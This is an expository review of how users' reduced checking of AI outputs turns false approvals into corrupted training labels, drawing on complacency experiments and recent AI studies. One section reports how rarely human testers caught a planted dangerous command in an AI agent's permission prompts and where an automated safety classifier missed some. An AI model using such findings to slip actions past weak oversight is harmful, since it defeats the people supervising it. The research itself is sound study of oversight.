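# How declining user checking of AI outputs corrupts the feedback used for training

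## What user feedback records and how it can be wrong

Companies that run AI assistants record how people respond to the outputs, and some train later models on those records. This practice assumes that a user who approves an output has some reason to think it is correct. But people tend to check an automated system less closely once it has usually been right. A user who has stopped checking will approve wrong outputs along with correct ones, and training then treats both as good examples.

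Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to make an online shop retry a card payment when the first attempt fails. The assistant's code treats a time-out as a failed payment, but the bank may have taken the money before the connection dropped, so some customers will pay twice. The assistant's last thirty changes all worked, so the developer sees that the tests pass and clicks "accept" without reading the code. The product stores the request, the code and a 1 for the approval. This is a false approval, an approval of an output that is wrong. The stored 1 is identical to the one recorded when a colleague accepts code after tracing every branch.

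In the developer survey reported in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25.0% of respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it, and 99.1% had at least once accepted code that later revealed a subtle bug. Such acceptances can become training data. GitHub announced that from 24 April 2026 it would train on the outputs that individual users of its coding assistant accept or modify, and on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, unless they opt out.

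### How a click becomes a training update

A feedback signal is anything a user does that a company records as a judgment of an output. A label is the value that training derives from that signal, typically 1 for a good output and 0 for a bad one. Labels can be used to train a model in several ways, and the effect of a false approval differs slightly between them.

The simplest method is fine-tuning on accepted outputs. Engineers keep the requests whose outputs users accepted, discard the rest, and train the model further on what remains, which makes it more likely to write the same text in response to similar requests. The payment code becomes an example for the model to imitate. A false rejection (rejecting a correct output) does less damage here because it only removes an example.

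Feedback can also train the assistant indirectly, through a second network called a reward model. The reward model learns from the labels to predict whether a user would approve a given output, and the assistant then trains to produce outputs that score well. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that Meta built from the heart emojis people attach to its chatbot's messages. Meta trained a classifier on a million examples to estimate the chance of a heart. The language model then wrote four candidate answers to a prompt, the classifier scored them, and training moved the model toward the highest-scoring one. Other reward models did the same for helpfulness and safety on other prompts. Reward models are useful because they generalise to outputs that no user has labelled, but this also spreads errors in the labels. If a reward model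 has learned from false approvals that developers like tidy retry loops, it will give high scores to faulty loops that no developer has seen.

Direct reinforcement learning uses the user's verdict as the reward, without a separate reward model. The algorithm makes accepted outputs more probable and rejected outputs less probable. Because no reward model averages over many users first, each false rejection pushes the model away from a correct output.

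Turning signals into labels can add more errors. In the Meta data, a response without a heart counted as 0, and only about 0.1% of messages received a heart. Responses labeled 0 therefore ranged from bad answers to excellent ones whose readers moved on without reacting.

### What each kind of signal reveals about checking

Checking means comparing an output with independent information before acting on it or approving it. The developer could test the payment code with a simulated time-out, or compare it with the bank's documentation. Reading the assistant's summary of the change would not count, since the summary can repeat the mistake.

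Explicit signals are judgments that users volunteer, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a typed complaint. They are scarce. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give thumbs ratings. A thumbs-up shows that the user liked something about the output, possibly just the tone. A complaint can show that somebody found a specific fault, as when the developer types "this charges people twice when the bank is slow". The developer may have found that fault by looking for it or heard about it from angry customers.

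Such complaints seem to contain information that models lack. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a model plant errors in good answers and write simulated user feedback on them, then asked the same model and a smaller one to repair the answers with and without that feedback. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for the larger model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the smaller one. Complaints taken from real conversations also raised the share, from 70% to 89% and from 26% to 53%, but there the automatic measure of a fix agreed poorly with human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.24, against 0.81 on the planted errors). Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had earlier found, in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, that using the content of users' feedback helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex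 ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the AI judges used in such comparisons, which often preferred the answer that left the problem unfixed.

Whoever is right, their experiments excluded positive feedback from the start because they were studying repairs. The encouraging result therefore covers complaints but not approvals. This difference seems important to both method and theory, because a user normally has to notice something before complaining but can approve without noticing anything.

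Other signals are decisions that the user must make in order to proceed, like "accept", "approve" or "merge". Because work stops without them, these signals are plentiful but hard to interpret. For *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), programmers reviewed recordings of their own sessions with a code-completion tool and labelled what they had been doing at each moment. They accepted 98% of suggestions when they were putting off thinking about them until later, but 12% when they were thinking about new code to write. Some of those who put off thinking wanted to see the suggestion with code highlighting or find out where it led, so users may accept a suggestion before they check it or delete it. The product's logs record none of this. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) makes the point formally. Usage records can be used to estimate the probability of acceptance given the code and the suggestion,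 but they don't capture the programmer's state of mind, which also affects acceptance.

Even a well-designed study can have trouble measuring reliance on AI. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* that counting acceptances lumps together people who relied on the AI and people whose own judgment happened to agree with it. Researchers sometimes separate the two by collecting an answer before showing the AI's and counting how often people switch. This doesn't work for a developer who delegates the payment code, because they never write a first answer. Timing helps a little. A developer who accepts forty lines of payment code in two seconds hasn't checked them, but a ten-minute pause may only mean that the developer was away.

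Implicit signals, such as copying an answer, leaving an edit in place, continuing the conversation or not complaining, require no judgment from the user. A user might put a copied answer straight into production or into a test. An edit that survives for months is real evidence because it has had the chance to fail. But the double charge appears only when the bank is slow, and until then the faulty code survives as well as sound code would.

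More detailed records of user behavior can help show whether someone read a response. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements and webcam-estimated gaze of 59 paid workers as they questioned language models about unfamiliar topics. Workers paid attention mostly to the early part of a response, and some barely read the response. With features from these records, the accuracy of predicting which of two responses a worker preferred rose from 55% to 64%. A product could use similar records to flag approvals of text that the user never scrolled through. These records would still not show whether the user checked the answer, since a person can read every word without comparing it with anything.

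### Complacency, bias and four patterns of label error

Psychologists studied this behaviour in cockpits and control rooms long before language models existed. They use the term "automation complacency" for monitoring an automated system less than some standard requires, so that its failures go unnoticed. The developer who stopped opening changes after thirty good ones was complacent if the standard was to open them. The definition needs a standard because reading every line might be a waste of time if only one change in ten thousand had a fault, and a trivial one.

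Automation bias means acting on an automated recommendation instead of examining the evidence oneself. A widely used definition, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias covers two kinds of error. A developer who merges the payment change because the assistant wrongly marked it "ready to merge" makes a commission error, which means following a wrong recommendation. Overlooking the time-out problem because the assistant raised no warning is an omission error. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats complacency and bias as overlapping, found both in novices and experts, and links complacency to situations where several tasks compete for attention.

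The stored label is 1 in all of these cases. It is also 1 if the developer read the code carefully but did not know enough to spot the fault, or spotted it and accepted the code anyway, planning to fix it later. A high rate of false approvals therefore does not by itself show that developers were complacent.

How wrong labels affect training depends on which outputs receive them. Here $x$ is a request together with its output, $y$ is the truth (1 if the output is right, 0 if wrong) and $\tilde{y}$ is the label. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026), for example, sets out the standard distinctions, which are based on what the chance of a wrong label depends on.

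- Random label noise depends on neither $x$ nor $y$. If a logging fault flips one record in twenty, the double charge and a flawless change each have a 5% chance of carrying the wrong label.
- Class-conditional noise depends on $y$ alone. Say the developer approves 40% of wrong changes and rejects 2% of right ones, and the 40% applies equally to the double charge and to a misspelt variable name.
- Feature-dependent noise varies with $x$. The editor underlines the misspelt name, so nobody approves it, while the double charge sits inside a familiar-looking loop and most people let it through.
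- Model-correlated label noise concentrates on the outputs where the model itself is wrong. The assistant writes the same time-out mistake into every payment feature, developers keep accepting it, and the labels end up wrong about the very thing the model is wrong about.

Feature dependence is to be expected, given how programmers read. Those interviewed for *Grounded Copilot* (2022) described checking suggestions by a kind of pattern matching, and they seemed to notice control structures before the flow of data or logic. Someone reading this way could easily miss a wrong assumption inside a well-formed loop.

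These categories of noise overlap more than the textbook versions suggest. Most of the theory was developed for classifiers, where the class is a property of the input, such as cat or dog. When users judge outputs, the class is whether the output is correct. Noise that depends only on the class will then be more frequent where the model is wrong, as long as users are more likely to approve a wrong output than to reject a right one. Feature dependence further concentrates the wrong labels on particular kinds of mistake.

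Average error rates can hide this. The method in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires the two error rates to sum to less than 1 for every instance, not just on average. In the example, this means developers must approve right payment code more often than wrong payment code, however well they judge other code.

### The claim, in three links

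The argument that declining checks corrupt training has three parts, and each could be false while the other two hold:

1. Users check an AI system less after it has usually been right.
2. Their approvals then go wrong on the outputs where the model errs.
3. Training on those approvals does harm that the same number of random label errors would not.

Showing that success reduces checking requires observing people over time, or varying a system's reliability and counting the failures they miss. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* reports the classic laboratory design, in which 40 people worked through a flight simulation while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions. They caught far fewer of the routine's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between low and high. A one-off survey can show that checking is low, but not that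 it fell or that success was the cause, since a heavy workload or dull code would produce the same answers.

Only a wrong output can receive a false approval, so part of the claim about where approvals go wrong is true by definition. It is still unclear whether users who check less skip the checks that were least likely to find errors. A developer might approve changes to button colours without reading them but still read any code that handles money. Checking would then fall a great deal with little effect on the accuracy of the labels. Settling this requires approval data, broken down by kind of output, for outputs whose correctness has been established independently. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* reports that developers who more often accepted code because it looked right also reported subtle bugs more often (a rank correlation of .66). This fits the claim, but both measures rely on the respondents'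 recollections.

The natural test of the claim about harm is to train the same model on two sets of labels with the same number of errors, random in one set and patterned in the other. Theory gives some reason to expect different results. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) shows that the most damaging label errors depend on the features of the examples, so any evaluation of label noise that ignores features is optimistic. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) is the nearest precedent for errors that follow the model. In its simulations, a label flips only where the model has made a false positive prediction, with probability $p$ that the mistake carries into the records. The simulations mostly use $p = 1$, which amounts to users never correcting the model, so the results describe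 a worst case. The harm could also be small in practice if automated tests or expert labels outweigh the user signals.

An earlier paper, *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020), covered most of this chain using a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die. If a doctor believes a wrong prediction and moves the patient to palliative care, the patient may die, and the prediction then looks correct in the hospital's records. When simulated clinicians followed every prediction, the model's false-positive rate rose with repeated updates. It rose more slowly when the clinicians were more sceptical. The paper mentions automation complacency and attributes it to the system's past correct predictions, but treats the psychology as out of scope. The researchers set clinicians' trust in the simulation as a number that either stayed constant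 or fell as the model's false positives rose. Complacency would instead raise trust with each correct prediction, and only experiments on people can establish whether this happens.

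## Laboratory experiments on how success changes checking

Research on complacency began in aviation. Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, describes the 1987 crash of a Northwest Airlines jet on take-off from Detroit, which killed 154 people. If the crew had used the taxi checklist, they would have found that the wing flaps were still retracted. The automatic warning that should have alerted them was out of order. Prinzel attributes the accident partly to complacency. But we cannot tell from a crash whether earlier success caused the lapse, since a crew may also skip a checklist because they are tired or late.

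One of the first laboratory tests found no sign of complacency. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), whose study Prinzel recounts, asked people to perform a simulated air-traffic-control task, some with an automated aid that advised them on avoiding collisions. The aid failed twice in a two-hour session, once early and once late. Participants responded faster to the late failure than to the early one, the opposite of what would be expected if complacency built up with experience. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh suspected that the session was too short to produce complacency and that the task was too simple, because participants had only one thing to monitor.

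### Constant and varying reliability

The flight simulation in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993) therefore kept participants busy. Over four 30-minute sessions they steered by hand, managed fuel and supervised an automated routine that detected and corrected system malfunctions. When the routine missed a malfunction, the participant had to notice it. According to Prinzel, the routine caught 87.5% of malfunctions throughout for one group and 56.25% for another, while for a third group it switched between these levels every ten minutes. (The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* puts the levels at 88% and 52%.)

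The review reports that participants detected 82% of the routine's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33% when it was constant. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was their only task, participants caught nearly every failure whether or not reliability varied.

Success rates do not explain the difference between the groups in this experiment, although researchers often cite it as evidence that reliable systems breed complacency. People supervising the worse constant routine, which missed almost half of all malfunctions, did about as badly as those supervising the better one. The varying routine succeeded about 72% of the time on average, more often than the worse constant routine, yet its supervisors caught far more of its failures. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh concluded that consistency was the main influence, whatever the level of reliability. Prinzel suggests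 an explanation from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form an impression of something while it seems unimportant and then fail to reconsider it once it matters. A routine whose performance visibly changes every ten minutes may force them to reconsider.

Prinzel reports that Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) found the same effect in a similar experiment. They moved the monitored display to the centre of the screen, and participants still missed failures when reliability was constantly high, so neglect of a gauge at the edge of their view cannot alone explain the effect.

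A routine that misses one malfunction in eight is still much less reliable than most cockpit equipment. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure*, gave participants one failure to find and varied when it occurred. Participants were less likely to catch the failure if it occurred late in a 30-minute session than if it occurred early. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, included a single failure across three sessions, again while participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand. Monitoring got worse as people gained experience with the system, and it was worst on the most demanding displays. Higher reliability was also associated with more trust and poorer monitoring.

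This last result seems to conflict with the 1993 finding that the level of reliability made no difference. Bailey and Scerbo studied levels of reliability they considered realistic, so the level may matter mainly when failures become very rare. Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, which preceded the paper, also found that people who reported trusting automation more and using it more often monitored less well. But this is a comparison between people, and those who dislike monitoring may choose to use more automation.

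These experiments mostly counted the failures that people caught. Someone who missed a failure may never have looked at the gauge, or may have looked and noticed nothing wrong. Telling these cases apart requires a record of what each person looked at.

### What people examine before they accept a diagnosis

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, built such a record into their task. The task is also closer to approving an AI output than gauge-watching is, because the automated aid proposed a specific answer and a person had to accept it or find another.

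In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When an alarm went off, they had to identify the fault, such as a blocked valve or a defective sensor, and send a repair order. The readings they needed were hidden until they clicked on a tank, flow meter or history graph, which then showed its reading for ten seconds. The computer logged every click. Any claim of complacency requires a standard for how much checking is enough, and the researchers had set one by working out beforehand which readings were needed to confirm each diagnosis. The simplest faults required two readings, the intermediate ones three or four, and the hardest two readings plus two test adjustments to the system.

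Fourteen students worked without help. The other 42 used one of three versions of an aid that diagnosed each fault. One only named the fault, another also listed the right actions, and the most automated one carried out the actions once the student confirmed. All the students had trained for a day and passed a test. The experimenters told the aided students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly over three 40-minute blocks before it got one wrong.

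Of the 42 aided students, 18 ordered the wrong repair. The three versions did not differ significantly, with 6, 7 and 5 students out of 14 making this commission error. Among the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so it was not hard for people with this training. The wrong advice therefore accounts for most of the errors.

The aid was still useful on the other faults, where students using it diagnosed about 100% correctly, compared with 91% for those working alone. If someone had used the students' decisions as training labels for the aid, nearly all the labels would have been right, but 43% of those on its one mistake would have been false approvals. False approvals can occur only when the aid is wrong, but the comparison with unaided students also shows that people who could identify the fault by themselves approved a wrong diagnosis when the aid supplied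 one.

The logs show that students opened fewer readings as the aid kept succeeding, though they cut back only on useful but nonessential ones. They opened 93.5% of the essential readings on average, with no significant decline over the three blocks. The difficulty of the fault had more effect than time. Students completed 97.6% of the essential steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest. On the hardest faults, students with the most automated aid tended to skip the test adjustments. Manzey and colleagues regard the decline in optional checks as sensible, because the students had learned which readings mattered.

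Eighteen students still followed the wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened every reading needed to refute it.

Students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while students who missed it kept to their usual pace even though the readings contradicted the aid's diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing" and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. They thought it unlikely that the students had seen the contradiction and trusted the aid anyway, since the readings were unambiguous and the students well trained. But reading times alone could not settle this, so they ran a second experiment in which they asked participants about it.

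### One failure against twenty successes

The second experiment used the most automated aid and 88 new students, divided into four groups of 22. Half of the students saw the aid make a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Within each half, one group then saw 5 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one, and the other saw 20. The experimenters told everyone to expect five 30-minute blocks so that nobody could guess when the session would end.

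The table gives the number of students in each group who followed the final wrong diagnosis.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.5%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Seeing the aid fail once made a clear difference, but the number of successes had no detectable effect. Among students who had never seen it fail, those who had seen 20 successes even made fewer errors than those who had seen 5. This suggests that never having seen a failure may matter more than how many successes a person has seen.

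The numbers are small, though. The difference between 9 and 2 errors is significant at the 0.03 level on the chi-squared test that Manzey and colleagues used, but an exact test on the same counts gives a p-value of 0.049. The null result is even weaker evidence. Errors fell from 6 of 44 after five successes to 5 of 44 after twenty, but the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from a fall of about 16 percentage points to a rise of about 12, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of success. Twenty successes in two hours may also differ from the hundreds that a regular user of an AI system accumulates over months.

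Trust ratings followed a different pattern from checking. In the groups that saw 20 successes, trust rose over the first three blocks among students who had seen no failure. It dropped sharply after an early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Yet students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the essential readings throughout, compared with 92.0% for the others. A company that surveyed its users might therefore find that trust had recovered from a mistake and wrongly conclude that users had stopped checking.

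After the final wrong diagnosis, the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked the students what they had examined and what it had shown. Of the eleven students who had followed the diagnosis, six had not opened all the essential readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, which would have fitted the diagnosis, but the reading they had opened was much too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and followed it anyway, and this student could not give a clear reason.

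The questionnaire tested memory, so some students may have noticed the low flow and then misremembered it to fit the diagnosis they had just accepted. Generally poor memory is a less likely explanation, because only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis failed to recall everything they had checked. Still, the looking-but-not-seeing result depends on four people in this experiment and on an inference from timing in the first.

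If this result holds, it limits what companies can learn from logs. Software can record that a developer opened the bank's documentation before accepting the payment code, but not whether the developer compared the two. A developer who skipped the comparison would not necessarily have unusually quick reviews, either. In the first experiment, students who later missed the wrong diagnosis had spent as long on each reading as the others while the aid was right, and differed from them only when it was wrong.

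### Which failures make people more careful

The protective effect of a failure seems to depend on the kind of failure. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, used the same spacecraft task with 24 students, one of whom they excluded for not following instructions. The aid raised an alarm when something broke and then diagnosed the fault. During training, half of the students saw it fail to raise the alarm for two of ten faults. The others saw it work perfectly and were told only that it might fail.

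In the main session, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then failed to announce the tenth. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80% missed this fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them. The next time the aid failed to announce a fault, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second missed it, because by then everyone had been able to learn from a real failure. Hearing about failures evidently helped students much less than experiencing them. The notices AI companies display about possible mistakes similarly only tell users about failures.

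But the students did not apply this lesson to the aid's diagnoses. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of them followed it, and the two groups did about equally badly. Both groups had also checked diagnoses equally poorly, opening on average 60% of the relevant readings. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper that found the reverse. Wrong diagnoses during training made students check later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them watch the system more closely while the alarm was silent.

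Users may distrust only the part of a system that has failed. This can be reasonable, but it means that the failures they happen to notice determine which feedback labels improve. For example, a developer whose assistant once wrote code that crashed may start running every change before accepting it. Running the code will not reveal a bug that charges a customer twice only when the bank is slow to respond.

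Users also have to notice a failure before they can learn from it. Bahner and colleagues made sure students knew about failures by having them write down every fault and then telling them how many they had missed. Most users of AI systems get no such report. Manzey and colleagues describe a self-reinforcing process in which success leads people to put less effort into checking, and when nothing bad seems to follow, they put in even less. The process depends on what people perceive, so a wrong output that someone approves without noticing the error has the same effect as a success, as may have happened with some of the developer's thirty apparently good changes.

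Bahner and colleagues found that about 80% of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had not opened all the relevant readings, while about 20% had opened them all and still followed it. Those who followed the wrong diagnosis had also checked less on the first nine faults, opening 49% of the relevant readings, against 89% for those who caught it. Records of checking can therefore help identify careless reviewers, although opening every reading does not prove that a reviewer was attentive.

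### Trust, workload, fatigue and rare errors

Learned trust is a natural explanation for these results, though it fits the spacecraft experiments less well. The idea is that each success makes people more confident in the system, so they check it less. The link between trust and poor monitoring in Bailey and Scerbo's studies supports this, as does the effect of an early failure. But trust rose with success in the second experiment of Manzey and colleagues while checks of the essential readings stayed level, and trust recovered after a failure without a matching fall in checking.

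Trust may also matter only relative to people's confidence in themselves. Prinzel cites work by Lee and Moray in which operators' reliance on automation depended on how their trust in it compared with their confidence in doing the job by hand. In Prinzel's own study, people who were more confident in their monitoring ability were less prone to complacency. A user who doesn't know how to check an answer might accept it even with little trust in the system that wrote it.

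Competing tasks have the strongest experimental support as a cause of reduced checking. In the 1993 study, people caught nearly every failure when monitoring was their only job, even though the routine was just as reliable as when they had other tasks, so success alone was not enough to cause the lapse in that setting. This could also explain why Thackray and Touchstone, whose participants had a single task, found no effect. If workload is the main cause, false approvals should be common among busy users from their first day with a product, and giving them fewer things to do at once should help more than reminding them that the system can fail. The spacecraft experiments cannot test this, because every student also had to log carbon dioxide levels and respond to a signal on the screen.

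Fatigue is harder to separate from success because both increase over a session. People may have missed Molloy and Parasuraman's late failure because the routine had worked until then or because they had been watching for longer. But fatigue cannot explain the difference between constant and varying reliability, because all the groups worked for the same time. Fatigue also did not show in the second spacecraft experiment, where students who worked for two hours made about as many errors as those who worked for half an hour.

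Errors may also go unnoticed simply because they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this without any automation in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. They asked people to look for a tool in cluttered images, somewhat like a baggage screener looking for a weapon. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, people tended to stop searching too soon to find one.

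If these rates applied to people reviewing 1,000 AI outputs, they would approve 35 of the wrong outputs when 500 were wrong. When only 10 were wrong, they would approve 3, or almost a third. So as a model improves, the labels can become more accurate overall while containing less information about the mistakes it still makes. This could happen even if nobody came to trust the model more.

The rarity of failures cannot fully explain why people miss them either. In the 1993 study, the group whose routine stayed at the lower level of reliability had the most failures, yet it missed more of them than the group whose routine varied.

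The clearest evidence that checking declines with experience comes from monitoring tasks, in which people must keep watching a system that doesn't prompt them to look. When the aid presented a diagnosis and the student had to respond to it, success reduced only the optional checks. Clicking "accept" on a proposed change is more like responding to a diagnosis. The older monitoring findings seem more relevant when a user leaves an AI agent to work unattended and steps in when something looks wrong, because that is closer to monitoring.

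### Whether reduced checking is a mistake

Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and complacency*, objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency. A person watching several things has to divide their attention, and it makes sense to look less often at whatever seldom needs attention. They will then miss some failures through no fault of their own. If someone looks at a gauge every 20 seconds and a fault shows for 10 seconds, they will catch it half the time. A pilot who looked more often would catch more faults but might fly the aircraft badly. On this view, people are complacent only if they look less often than the best available strategy requires.

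*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this idea to a flight simulation by assigning penalties to different ways of dividing attention. In the model, the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. The paper applies the model to earlier data and finds that people supervising automation with constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently than the model recommends but improved over time. It argues that this does not fit complacency, which should make monitoring worse as successes accumulate. The model also makes it hard to defend all reduced checking as sensible. If reliability does not affect the best strategy, people should monitor automation of constant and varying reliability in the same way, so large differences between the groups mean that at least one is not following the best strategy.

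Manzey and colleagues accept Moray and Inagaki's demand for a standard, so they worked out in advance which readings were essential. By that standard, the students who dropped optional readings behaved sensibly and those who skipped essential ones did not. But the standard covers only where people look, so the 11 students who opened everything and still accepted the wrong diagnosis would meet it.

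The dispute matters less for training, since an approval given without checking is not evidence that the output is right, even when the decision not to check was sensible. Unchecked approvals can therefore corrupt the feedback even if users are neither irrational nor lazy.

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) make a more basic criticism in *Human factors and folk models*, where complacency is their main example of a folk model, an everyday notion that researchers mistake for a scientific explanation. They argue that saying a crew missed a fault because they were complacent replaces one label with another without identifying any measurable process. Such explanations are also hard to refute, since any missed fault can count as evidence of complacency, and people easily extend them to situations they were never meant to cover.

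This seems right about many accident reports. Researchers who study the related ideas of trust and mental workload have replied that both can be measured through behaviour, physiology and ratings, and that theories about them make testable predictions. The spacecraft experiments support a similar reply for complacency. They separately counted readings that people never opened, readings they opened without taking in, and contradictions they noticed but dismissed. They also tested the idea that success steadily erodes checking. If it did, students should have opened fewer essential readings as the session went on, but they did not.

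The rates at which students followed a wrong diagnosis cannot simply be applied to people reviewing AI outputs. The students had a day of training, an explicit instruction to check, and readings that could confirm or rule out each diagnosis within seconds. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may have none of these.

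## Experiments with people reviewing current AI systems

Several recent experiments measure how many wrong outputs people approve when they review today's AI systems, and a few try to find out why.

### One dangerous command per tester

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes code and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks for permission before it acts. In August 2026 Anthropic switched many users to a mode in which an automated classifier reviews each action instead. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) compares that classifier with human reviewers.

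A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

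Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) caught the dangerous command. If a company had used their answers as labels, the other 910 dangerous commands would have gone into the training data as acceptable.

How informative an approval is also depends on how often people approve safe commands. Discrimination, written $J$, is the approval rate of right outputs minus the approval rate of wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for a reviewer whose approvals carry no information. Anthropic does not report how often the testers approved safe commands, but even if they approved every one, $J$ would be at most $1 - 0.864 = 0.136$. An approval would then multiply the odds that a command was safe by only $1/0.864$, or about 1.16. Prior odds of 99 to 1 would rise to about 115 to 1. A refusal would be far more informative, since in this best case testers refuse only dangerous commands.

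The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The ceiling on $J$ falls with it, from 0.17 to 0.05.

The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), though Anthropic does not say how many safe commands it would also have blocked. Testers caught 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked (15%), but 6 of the 116 that it let through (5%). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (a chi-squared test gives p of about 0.005). The testers were therefore less likely to catch the commands that the classifier missed, which is where their judgment would have been most useful as a correction.

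One reason to be careful with these numbers is that Anthropic was comparing its own product with the alternative in that product's announcement. Another is that the testers were probably more careless than developers at work, because they had no project of their own to protect and may have assumed that a test environment held nothing worth losing. However, knowing that someone was evaluating them should have made them more careful.

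The drop from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to have passed 50 prompts before the command appeared, the group that saw it later would have been less careful from the start. Anthropic does not explain how the vendor chose when to show the command.

Even with random timing, the long run of harmless commands may not have caused the drop. Fatigue and the habit of clicking the same button also build up over a session. Separating their effects from that of the harmless commands would require a comparison group that worked for just as long but saw fewer prompts, or one that had already encountered a bad command and knew it was bad.

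### When rejecting an output takes more work

People may also approve wrong outputs because approval is easier. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,784 online annotators in the United States. Each annotator saw ten tables from company reports. For each one, they had to say whether a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions, supposedly produced by an AI, was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and modelled the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made in earlier work.

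Half of the annotators only had to mark figures they thought were wrong, while the other half also had to type in the correct ones. The second group approved more of the wrong figures but rejected fewer of the right ones. Overall accuracy was therefore similar, at 68% with the extra work and 66% without it, and a regression with controls found no difference. A company that tracked only the accuracy of its labels would have missed the increase in false approvals.

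Many AI products similarly make it easier to accept an output than to reject it. The developer from the payment example can accept the code with one click, but rejecting it means writing another request or fixing the code by hand. Even a developer who has never trusted the assistant therefore has a reason to accept.

Beck and colleagues also offered half of the annotators a bonus of £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no consistent effect, perhaps because the sum was small and most people could not expect to win it.

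Attitudes to AI made more difference. A week earlier, 1,230 of the annotators had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views approved more wrong figures and were less accurate overall, even after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. Attitudes can't be randomly assigned, so some other trait of sceptical people could explain this. But if the link is causal, it would make feedback from products less reliable, because the people who choose to use an AI system every day probably like AI more than average.

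The type of error also mattered a lot. Annotators caught 82% of figures with garbled digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of figures that broke the task's rules about which emissions count, even though those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. This is feature-dependent noise, and it may have little to do with how much people check, because an annotator who studied the table but misunderstood the rules would approve the same wrong figure as one who never looked.

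### Whether people learn from an assistant's mistakes

Half of the annotators saw three correct figures first, and the other half saw three wrong ones. These first three did not meaningfully affect how people judged the remaining seven, though Beck and colleagues had expected them to. In the spacecraft experiments, by contrast, a single early failure made students much less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis later.

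Differences between the designs could explain this. Four of the remaining seven figures were wrong, so annotators who had started with three correct ones soon saw many errors. The tutorial had also shown everyone an example of a wrong figure. Beck and colleagues describe no feedback to the annotators, so those who missed the early errors had no reason to become more careful.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of feedback directly. Students first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. They then discussed five of these with an "advisor", a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with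 the student, and the researchers counted how often students switched to its answer.

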